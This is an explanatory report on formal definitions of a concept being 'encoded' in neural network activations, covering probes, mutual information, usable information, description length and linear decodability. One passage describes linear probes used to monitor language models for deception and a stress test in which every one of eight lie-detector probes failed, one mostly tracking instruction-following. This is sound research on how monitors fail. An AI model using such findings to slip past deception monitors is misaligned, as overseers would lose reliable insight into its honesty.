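# What it means for a concept to be encoded in a neural network's representations: formal definitions and their tests

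## What are a representation and a concept, and why does "encoded" need a definition?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output, such as the word "zebra". Along the way, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Researchers often report that these numbers "encode" a concept, such as stripes in a network that classifies photographs, gender in one that processes text, or truth in a chatbot. But "encode" can refer to several different claims, and some can be true of a network when others are false.

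### Activations and latent space

A network computes in layers. Each layer applies a fixed rule to the list of numbers from the previous layer to produce a new list. Training adjusts the numbers inside those rules, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers.

Because the layers run one after another, a researcher can cut the network at any of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, write the cut like this:

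$$f = l \circ g, \qquad g:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{H}, \qquad l:\mathcal{H}\to\mathcal{Y}$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible outputs. The function $g$ is everything before the cut and $l$ is everything after it. The small circle means "first $g$, then $l$", so $f(x) = l(g(x))$. The vector $h = g(x)$ is the *activation* or *representation* of the input $x$ at that layer. Two photographs with the same $h$ must produce the same output, because $l$ receives only $h$.

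The *latent space* of a layer is the space $\mathcal{H}$ in which its activations lie. If the layer produces $d$ numbers, the latent space has $d$ dimensions and each input becomes one point in it. When people describe distances, directions and regions "inside" a network, they are describing these points. Latent spaces usually have many dimensions. For example, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines ResNet-50, an image classifier whose last block before the output produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, or about 100,000 numbers per photograph.

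Language models keep a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, so a researcher has to pick a token as well as a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a running total, which the field calls the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the last token of the sentence, because attention lets that position draw on all the words before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main model, that leaves a choice of 32 layers, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers. Strictly, $f = l \circ g$ then holds only if $h$ includes the vectors at every token, because later layers can still draw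 on the earlier words. Most studies use the single vector anyway.

### Concepts

A *concept*, in this literature, is a property that inputs have or lack. There are two common ways to pin one down.

A concept can be defined by a labelling rule, a function that assigns every possible input its correct label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) define concepts this way in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and their labels can be categories or numbers as well as yes or no. A concept can also be defined by example. A researcher collects a positive set $\mathcal{P}^c$ of inputs that have the concept $c$ and a negative set $\mathcal{N}^c$ of inputs that lack it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) suggest photographs of striped objects for the first set and random photographs for the second, and they got results with as few as 30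 images from a search engine. Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the two sets the same size and split a concept with several values, such as colour, into several yes-or-no concepts.

Neither method uses the network. A researcher can train a network to name animals without ever giving it a label for stripes, then test how its activations relate to stripes. But the examples chosen for a concept also share features the researcher didn't intend. Kim and colleagues collected pictures for the concept "CEO" and then ranked photographs of stripes by how well their activations matched that concept. The top three were all pinstripes, probably because executives often wear suits.

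A labelling rule can also divide examples in an unhelpful way. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and others on a language model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Simple classifiers using the model's activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model kept poor track of the board.

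Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for. Networks may well contain such units, but nearly all formal definitions of encoding start from labelled examples, and people cannot collect positive examples of a property they don't recognise.

A small invented case makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph, choosing among tiger, zebra, lion and cow, and suppose the latent space at the chosen layer has only two dimensions. The photographs of each animal land in one tight cluster. The four clusters contain equal numbers of photographs, and their centres are the corners of a square:

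| Animal | Centre of cluster | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

The concept is "stripes". The positive set contains the tigers and zebras, at two opposite corners, and the negative set contains the lions and cows, at the other two. The animals and the concept come from Crabbé and van der Schaar, who wanted a concept that cuts across the classes the network learned to distinguish. The coordinates are not from their work and were chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

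### Probes and held-out data

People can't tell whether a sentence is true by looking at the 4,096 numbers in a network's activation, so researchers train a second, much simpler model to detect this. Alain and Bengio called such a model a *probe* and compared it to a thermometer, which takes a reading at one spot without changing what it measures. To train a probe, researchers run the network on inputs with known labels, record the activation for each input, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The network's weights stay frozen.

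The most common kind is the linear probe with a yes-or-no answer:

$$p(\text{concept present}\mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each coordinate of $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds the results and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Fitting the probe means finding $w$ and $b$. If the concept is a quantity, such as a city's latitude, the probe is a regressor instead of a classifier.

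*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses "encoding" more narrowly than this report does. It calls a model that predicts properties of the input from the activations a "decoding probe", and a model that predicts the activations from those properties an "encoding probe".

Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's own separate set of labelled examples. Changing any of the four may change the score, so an accuracy of 87.8%, for example, never measures the network alone.

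A probe can also score well for a reason unrelated to the concept. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to $d+1$ points labelled yes or no without error, even if the labels were chosen by coin toss, as long as no three points lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on. A linear probe can therefore fit random labels perfectly when there are 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions. For this reason, researchers fit the probe on one part of their labelled examples, the *training data*, and score it on the rest, the *held-out data*.

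*RAPTOR* (2026) tested linear classifiers on six datasets, with subjects ranging from the locations of cities to sarcasm, at each of 28 layers. In 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, a classifier separated the training examples perfectly. When nearly every combination gets a perfect training score, the score can't be used to decide which concepts a network encodes.

Testing on held-out data is a much better way to tell whether a probe has found a real difference. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested probes on three models that take both images and text. It randomly labeled half of 1,000 activations from each model 0 and the other half 1, then scored the probes on examples left out of the fitting. Average accuracy was between 47 and 49%, near chance, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. The same kind of probe reached at least 99% when the labels marked whether the model had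 received a real image or random noise.

Held-out data cannot reveal a quirk that it shares with the training data. Poulis and colleagues trained probes for truth on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, these probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on sentences containing "not", the probes in layers 4 to 10 got the answers backwards, labeling true sentences false. This error disappeared in the middle layers. Someone who tested layer 6 only on affirmative sentences would have concluded that the probe was excellent at detecting truth.

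### What "encoded" can mean

Suppose a probe for stripes does well on held-out photographs, and someone writes that the network encodes stripes. They might mean any of these things:

- Information is present: the activation would improve a guess about stripes, given some calculation, however complicated.
- A linear readout works: a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus a constant, predicts stripes better than a constant alone.
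- One direction carries the concept: adding stripes to an animal and changing nothing else moves the activation the same way every time.
- A region holds it: striped animals predominate in some part of latent space, whatever its shape, and unstriped ones predominate outside.
- The model uses it: altering whatever in the activation stands for stripes alters the output to match.

These claims are easy to confuse. Alain and Bengio illustrate how far the first two can differ by printing a photograph of a lion next to the raw contents of an image file, shown as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the picture, but they don't help a person who needs to spot the lion quickly. The last claim is also independent of the others, since a network might contain a fact in a readable form and never use it.

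Belinkov complained in 2021 that probing papers used words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. The definitions offered since then differ. Crabbé and van der Schaar count a concept as encoded when it meets a version of the region claim. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it, so a good probe score alone would not be enough. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found three broad notions of representation among philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists: a state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or in a usable form, and a state that the system actually uses. They do not favor one, because the three suit different research projects.

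That seems right, but it means that anyone who makes a claim has to be specific. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation can be true or false only once whoever makes it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They also want that person to say whether the concept can merely be read from the activations or helps produce the output. The Paris sentences show why the layer and the data need to be specified.

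A vague definition of "encoded" does the most harm when people want to rely on a claim that a model encodes a concept. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), practitioners increasingly use linear probes to monitor models for untruthfulness and deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on cases where truth is separated from something that usually accompanies it, and each probe failed at least one test. In one test, the model is given a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and told to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. One of the probes had been trained on about 130,000 responses, far more than any of the others. On answers from the model Llama 3.3 70B, it scored a random honest answer above a random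 falsehood 91% of the time when the falsehoods came from the model playing characters such as a flat-earther, but only 3% of the time on the bracket test. This suggests that much of what the probe measured was whether the model had followed instructions.

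## Is a concept encoded whenever the activations carry information about it?

The weakest meaning of "encoded" is that the activations carry information about the concept. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory provides a standard measure of that information, but defining encoding this way would count far too many concepts as encoded.

### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activation. If the concept's label $C$ takes the value $c$ with probability $p(c)$, its entropy is

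$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

The unit is the bit. A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is "yes" nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because always guessing "yes" would already do well. The conditional entropy $H(C\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation $h$. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

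$$I(C;h) = H(C) - H(C\mid h)$$

In the example with four clusters of animals, half the photographs show stripes, so $H(C)$ is 1 bit. The activation determines which cluster a photograph belongs to, and therefore whether the animal has stripes, so the mutual information is also 1 bit, the maximum possible. This calculation doesn't depend on the positions of the clusters, so the result would be the same if the zebras and lions swapped corners.

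Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that mutual information is what a probe ought to estimate. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(C;h) \ge H(C) - H_q(C\mid h)$$

Here $H_q(C\mid h)$ is the probe's surprise, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label, averaged over examples. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advised using the best probe available, however complicated. Other researchers had worried that a complicated probe might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, if encoding means mutual information, learning the task is the same as revealing what the network encodes.

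### Why nearly everything counts as encoded

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem about what happens to mutual information when someone computes on data. For any function $t$,

$$I(C;t(x)) \le I(C;x)$$

Anyone who has $x$ can compute $t(x)$, so $x$ provides at least as much information as $t(x)$. A layer's activation is a function of the input, $h = g(x)$, so no layer can contain more information about stripes than the input photograph, or more about grammar than the input sentence.

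Now suppose that $g$ is *injective*, meaning that different inputs never produce the same activation. Then a function $g^{-1}$ exists that recovers the input from the activation, and the inequality also applies to that function:

$$I(C;x) = I(C;g^{-1}(h)) \le I(C;h)$$

The two inequalities together force $I(C;h) = I(C;x)$. The layer contains exactly as much information about the concept as the input does.

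Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion for BERT, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. They assumed injectivity, meaning that different sentences get different vectors. They reasoned that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so an exact match is extremely unlikely. On that assumption, a researcher knows before running any experiment that BERT's vectors contain as much information about syntax as the sentences do.

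*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most current chatbots, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. With probability one, different prompts have different vectors at the last token. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because for any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives them different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside that set, and the steps of gradient descent don't move them into it.

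They also looked for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same last-token vector. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. Using the vectors at every position in GPT-2 Small, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. Collisions are still possible, for example if two words have identical starting vectors or if rounding merges nearby values, although they found none in the rounded models they tested.

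This makes mutual information unsuitable as a definition of encoding for these models. The last-token vector carries full information about every property that the prompt determines, including its language, its topic and whether it contains an odd number of letter e's. The proof also covers networks before training, so a network with random weights "encodes" every such property as completely as a trained one. Because mutual information with these properties is the same at every layer, and the same before and after training, it doesn't measure what people want to know when they ask about encoding.

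The proof doesn't extend to image classifiers, which can map different photographs to the same activation. But the data-processing inequality still applies to them, so no layer can carry more information about a concept than the raw pixels do.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that real probes measure something other than information. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of words in eleven languages, using either BERT's vector or a fixed vector that depends only on the word. In theory, BERT's vector must contain at least as much information, since it identifies the word. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data, and urged others to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

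### Counting only usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition of information that takes the observer's computing power into account. Its motivating example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are nearly worthless to anyone who can't.

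The repair is to specify in advance which predictors an observer can use. Xu and colleagues call this set the *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor $f$ in it takes an activation $h$ and returns a probability $f[h](c)$ for each label $c$. It must also return probabilities when it receives no activation at all, a case they write as $\varnothing$. Two quantities then replace the two entropies:

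$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid\varnothing) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](c)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](c)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the predictor's surprise at the correct label. It is 0 if the predictor gave that label a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 1/100. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over examples, and "inf" picks the lowest average that predictors in the family can reach or approach. *Predictive V-information* is the difference:

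$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid h)$$

(Xu and colleagues write $X$ for what the predictor receives and $Y$ for what it predicts, so their version is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$.) The first term is the lowest average surprise that an observer limited to $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without the activation, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with the activation. The difference is the number of bits by which the activation reduces that surprise.

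The family must meet one condition, "optional ignorance", which means that an observer can always ignore the activation and make the same prediction every time. A linear probe meets it because setting all its weights to zero leaves only its constant term. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If the concept is a quantity, V-information for a suitable linear family equals the concept's variance multiplied by the regression's $R^2$ (the share of variance explained).

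With the four clusters, the activations and the concept stay fixed while the answer moves with $\mathcal{V}$:

| Predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ | Surprise without $h$ | Surprise with $h$ | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear probes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Rules that single out one corner | 1 bit | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits |
| All functions of both coordinates | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

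A rule in the third row checks whether the activation is in one chosen corner, and gives one probability of stripes if it is and another if it isn't. If that corner is the tigers', the rule predicts stripes with certainty for the quarter of photographs that show tigers. Among the other three quarters, one photograph in three shows stripes, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all the photographs is therefore 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits. The value for linear probes is zero because the striped animals sit at opposite corners, as the next section explains.

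Processing can increase V-information but never mutual information. Suppose the next layer multiplies the two coordinates and keeps only the product, which is 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. A linear probe, which could extract no information about stripes from the two coordinates, can now get arbitrarily close to the full bit. But mutual information with the *animal* has fallen from 2 bits to 1, because the product doesn't distinguish tigers from zebras or lions from cows.

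Computing $t(x)$ can increase V-information without contradicting the data-processing inequality. The argument from that inequality assumes that anyone who has $x$ can compute $t(x)$, but an observer limited to $\mathcal{V}$ may be unable to. In the encryption case, $t$ is decryption. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies V-information to datasets, also points out that computing a feature adds no information but can make existing information easier to use. V-information fits the common view of what networks do far better than mutual information does, since people usually stack layers to make the answer easier to extract.

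V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Mutual information estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, and an activation may have thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in an estimate of V-information typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, provided the family isn't too complex.

### Charging for the probe

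A predictive family excludes some predictors entirely but does not penalize the ones it includes, however complex they are. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead penalizes the probe for its complexity.

They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same probe $p$, sending $n$ labels would cost

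$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(c_i\mid h_i)$$

bits, the probe's total surprise. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to pay for that as well. The total is the *description length* of the labels, and a shorter one means that the activations are more clearly organized around the concept.

There are two ways to set the price of the probe. In the *variational code*, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over possible probe weights. Alice then describes the weights by a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow where a weight has to be exact and wide where it doesn't. The cost is

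$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(c_i\mid h_i)$$

The first term measures how far $\beta$ departs from $\alpha$, so it is large for a probe with many finely tuned weights. The second is the expected surprisal when we draw the probe's weights $\theta$ from $\beta$.

In the *online code*, Alice and Bob agree only on a probe architecture and a training procedure, and Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both train a probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this until every label is sent. The total message is short if the probe learns the concept from few examples.

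Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of the four animals. Sending their labels without using the activations takes 1,000 bits. If a probe that recognizes the two striped corners takes 50 bits to describe (an invented figure), the total falls to about 50. If someone had labelled each photograph by coin toss, the probe could only memorize the labels, and describing it would take as many bits as sending them. One limitation is that description lengths are comparable only when the sets of labels are the same size. A 50-bit probe takes more bits than the labels for 40 photographs, but its length is negligible compared with the labels for a million.

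Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task in which every distinct word has a random tag. At ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was shorter for the real tags (163,000 bits) than for the random ones (267,000 bits). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

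They then replaced all the weights above the lowest layer with random ones. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, accuracy at the next layer up dropped only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description became 31% longer. So description length can distinguish trained weights from random ones, which mutual information could not do for the transformers above.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, both limit computation and count the length of the model. They look for the shortest total description of a dataset using only programs that run within a time limit. The length of the program counts as structure, which they call epiplexity, and the rest counts as randomness for an observer with that time limit. They use this to judge training data, not activations. But their rough estimate of structure, the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, is essentially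 what Voita and Titov count as the probe's share of the online code's length.

### Three levels of representation

These measures correspond to different levels in the survey by Baker and colleagues, who number their three notions of representation:

- **Level 1, representations as information.** A state represents whatever it statistically depends on. Any function of the input that isn't constant qualifies, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement.
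- **Level 2, representations as usable.** The information must also bear on the system's goals, or be in a format that the system could feasibly act on, or both. The retina's signals contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat in a maze might have the opposite: a clear internal record of the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food.
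- **Level 3, representations as used.** The state must actually affect what happens downstream, which is a question about causes and needs different experiments.

Mutual information belongs to Level 1. V-information and description length belong to Level 2. They concern the format of the information, since neither depends on whether the network uses the concept.

Level 1 lacks a notion of error. Suppose a brain area responds to an electrical socket exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, the area correctly represents "face or socket". A researcher can call the response to the socket a mistake only by assuming that the area's task is to find people, which is a Level 2 assumption.

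A state can qualify as a representation at a higher level without qualifying at a lower one. For example, a mouse may be able to use an imagined route through a maze for planning even if the imagined route carries no information about the mouse's present surroundings. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than they used in their publications, and nobody said they thought about it at a lower level.

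Some philosophers require more than usable information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes three things: natural information, such as what smoke carries about fire; statistical encoding, which includes the activations of neural networks; and "content-manipulable representation". Such a representation stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards. Mutual information, however high, cannot establish that a state meets these conditions.

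### Who chooses the predictors?

The obvious objection to V-information is that the result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. The table for the four clusters gives 0, 0.31 and 1 bit for the same concept in the same activations. Once a family contains every constant prediction, adding predictors can never lower the figure, and can raise it as far as the full mutual information. The choice also affects comparisons between networks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representations that appear different under a limited family of predictors may be equivalent under a more powerful one.

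Some of this relativity is harmless. An encrypted file is likewise readable only to people who have the key, and that involves no contradiction. The relativity becomes a problem when nothing constrains the choice of family, because a researcher could then try several and report the one that gave the preferred answer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the network that receives the activation. For example, the probe should be linear if a linear layer comes next, or an attention head with freshly trained weights if an attention head comes next. The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ then depends on the network rather than on the researcher's taste.

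They tested this on syntax trees, which record the dependencies between words in a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. Their attention-head probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, somewhat less from two related models, and far less from an untrained copy of BERT. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so the earlier choice of $\mathcal{V}$ missed about 5 bits that an attention head could extract.

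The principle removes much of the arbitrariness, but a researcher still has to decide which part of the network counts as the receiver. In a modern language model, the vector at layer 6 goes to the attention heads and feedforward network of the next layer, and its contents remain available to every later layer. All the later layers together can compute far more than a single attention head can. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything they could compute with any weights, it may be so large that V-information comes close to mutual information again, and nearly everything counts as encoded. So a claim about usable information has to specify which component could use it.

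Showing that a component could extract information also doesn't show that it does, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the two as separate findings. The family $\mathcal{V}$ contains attention heads with every possible weight setting, while each head in BERT has only one. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's own heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled syntax trees, although several heads might each be using part of the information.

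## When can a concept be read off by a linear function?

A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$, which mathematicians call an *affine* function, although most papers on probing call it "linear". There are two common standards for whether such a function can read off a concept. *Linear separability* requires the function to be positive for every positive example and negative for every negative one. *Linear decodability* only requires it to predict the concept better than a constant guess does. The two standards are easy to confuse, and neither is the same as good accuracy.

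### Linear separability and concept activation vectors

Positive and negative examples of a concept $c$ are linearly separable if some vector $w$ and number $b$ satisfy

$$w\cdot h+b>0 \ \text{ for all } h\in g(\mathcal{P}^c), \qquad w\cdot h+b<0 \ \text{ for all } h\in g(\mathcal{N}^c)$$

Here $g(\mathcal{P}^c)$ is the set of activations that the positive examples produce, and $g(\mathcal{N}^c)$ is the set that the negative examples produce. The points where $w\cdot h+b=0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points towards the side with the positive examples.

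Kim and colleagues named $w$ the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. To get the CAV for stripes, they train a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped photographs from those of random ones, and use the classifier's weights. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, trains the classifier by minimizing the cross-entropy from the previous section, which is the average surprise at the correct label.

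In the example with four clusters, "cat" is a linearly separable concept. Tigers at (1, 1) and lions at (1, −1) are cats, while zebras at (−1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1) are not. With $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, cats score 1 and the other animals score −1. But $w=(1,0.5)$ also works, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5 for the cats and −1.5 and −0.5 for the others. Any $w=(1,a)$ with $a$ between −1 and 1 separates the clusters, so there is no single correct CAV. Similarly, Walker rotated fitted vectors and found that the classifier's loss stayed fairly low through a considerable turn. Walker instead finds pairs of positive and negative activations that face each other across the boundary, and fits a vector that lines up with the differences within those pairs.

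Kim and colleagues warn that fitting a classifier to a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV even though there is no concept to find. They therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and reject a concept unless the results are consistent.

Stripes are not linearly separable in the four clusters. Suppose some $w$ and $b$ separated them, with positive scores for striped animals and negative scores for the others. The scores of tigers and zebras would both be positive, so their sum would be positive too. That sum is $2b$, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) cancel. The scores of lions and cows would both be negative, but their sum is also $2b$. Since $2b$ can't be both positive and negative, no line separates the striped animals from the others.

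### When a linear function beats a constant

Linear decodability depends on how a researcher scores predictions. A *loss* measures numerically how bad a prediction is, given the correct label. A loss is *convex* if the average loss of two predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the class means settle the matter. No affine function beats the best constant under any convex loss if and only if

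$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid C=1]=\mathbb{E}[h\mid C=0]$$

The activations *linearly guard* the concept when the positive and negative examples have the same average activation. The rest of the activations' arrangement, such as their spread or number of clusters, makes no difference.

For the first half of the proof, suppose the positive and negative examples have the same mean $\mu$, and take any affine function $w\cdot x+b$. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the function's average loss on the positive examples is at least its loss at $\mu$, and likewise for the negative examples. Its total loss is therefore at least that of always predicting the constant $w\cdot\mu+b$. So for every affine function, some constant predictor does at least as well.

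Now suppose the means differ. Write $\mu_1$ for the mean of the positive examples, $\mu_0$ for the mean of the negative ones and $p$ for the share of examples that are positive. Start with a logistic probe whose weights are all zero and whose constant term makes it predict $p$ every time, which is the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

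$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

if the loss uses natural logarithms. This is not zero, so a small step of the weights in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant. Belrose and colleagues prove this half for any number of classes and for other losses that meet certain conditions.

It follows that linearly separable examples are always linearly decodable. If a linear function is positive for all the positive examples and negative for all the others, it is also positive at the mean of the positive examples and negative at the mean of the others, so the two means must differ.

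In the four clusters, the striped animals (tigers and zebras) and the unstriped ones (lions and cows) have the same mean, (0, 0). Stripes are therefore not linearly decodable, which is why the V-information about them was zero for linear probes in the previous section.

Belrose and colleagues also used the theorem to erase concepts. Their method, LEACE, makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. After they used it to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

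Whether the condition holds depends on the mix of examples. If a researcher collected twice as many tigers as zebras, the mean for striped animals would move to (1/3, 1/3), and stripes would become linearly decodable even though the network and its four clusters had stayed the same. The means also almost never coincide exactly in a finite sample. If someone labelled photographs by coin toss, the two means would usually differ slightly by chance, and a linear function would beat a constant on those photographs. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erasure with LEACE guarantees equal means on the data used to fit it, but not on new data. Knowing only that a concept is linearly decodable is therefore of little use for real activations. It is more useful to know how far the probe beats a constant on held-out data.

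Whether a linear function can read off a concept can also change within a subgroup. Among cats alone, the second coordinate separates striped from unstriped, since it is 1 for tigers and −1 for lions. It also separates zebras from cows, but with the signs reversed, so the two patterns cancel when all four animals are together. In a medical example, a study by He and colleagues used LEACE to equalize the mean activations of chest X-rays with and without a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it was still possible to tell from the activations who had a tube.

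### Why a useless probe can be 75% accurate

A straight line can still classify three of the four clusters correctly. The rule "striped if $h_1+h_2-1$ is positive" separates the tigers from the other clusters, so it is wrong only about zebras. Giving every animal the same label is right for two of the four clusters.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. It depends only on which side of the line each photograph falls, whereas a convex loss also depends on how far the score is from where it should be. The table treats the rule as a logistic probe, which turns each score into a probability of stripes:

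| Animal | Score | Probability of stripes | Surprise at correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 bits |
| Zebra | −3 | 0.05 | 4.40 bits |
| Lion | −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 bits |
| Cow | −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 bits |

The probe's average surprise is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from predicting 50% every time. Dividing its weights and constant by ten makes it less confident, which lowers its average surprise to 1.005 bits and leaves its accuracy at 75%. No choice of weights can bring the average surprise below 1 bit.

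If the class means are equal, both classes must have the same average score, but the share of each class that scores above zero can differ. Here the average is −1 for both striped and unstriped animals, because the zebras' very low score offsets the tigers' high one. Half the striped photographs score above zero, while none of the unstriped ones do.

Fitting a logistic probe to these clusters would set all the weights to zero, since that minimizes the loss, and the probe's accuracy would be 50%. To find the 75% line, a researcher would have to minimize the number of errors instead of the logistic loss.

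He and colleagues make a similar point about AUROC, a common measure equal to the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three striped photographs score 1 and a fourth scores −3, while four unstriped photographs all score 0. The striped photograph scores higher in 75% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But both groups average 0, so a logistic probe fitted optimally to these scores would give the same output for every photograph, and its AUROC on the same data would be 0.5.

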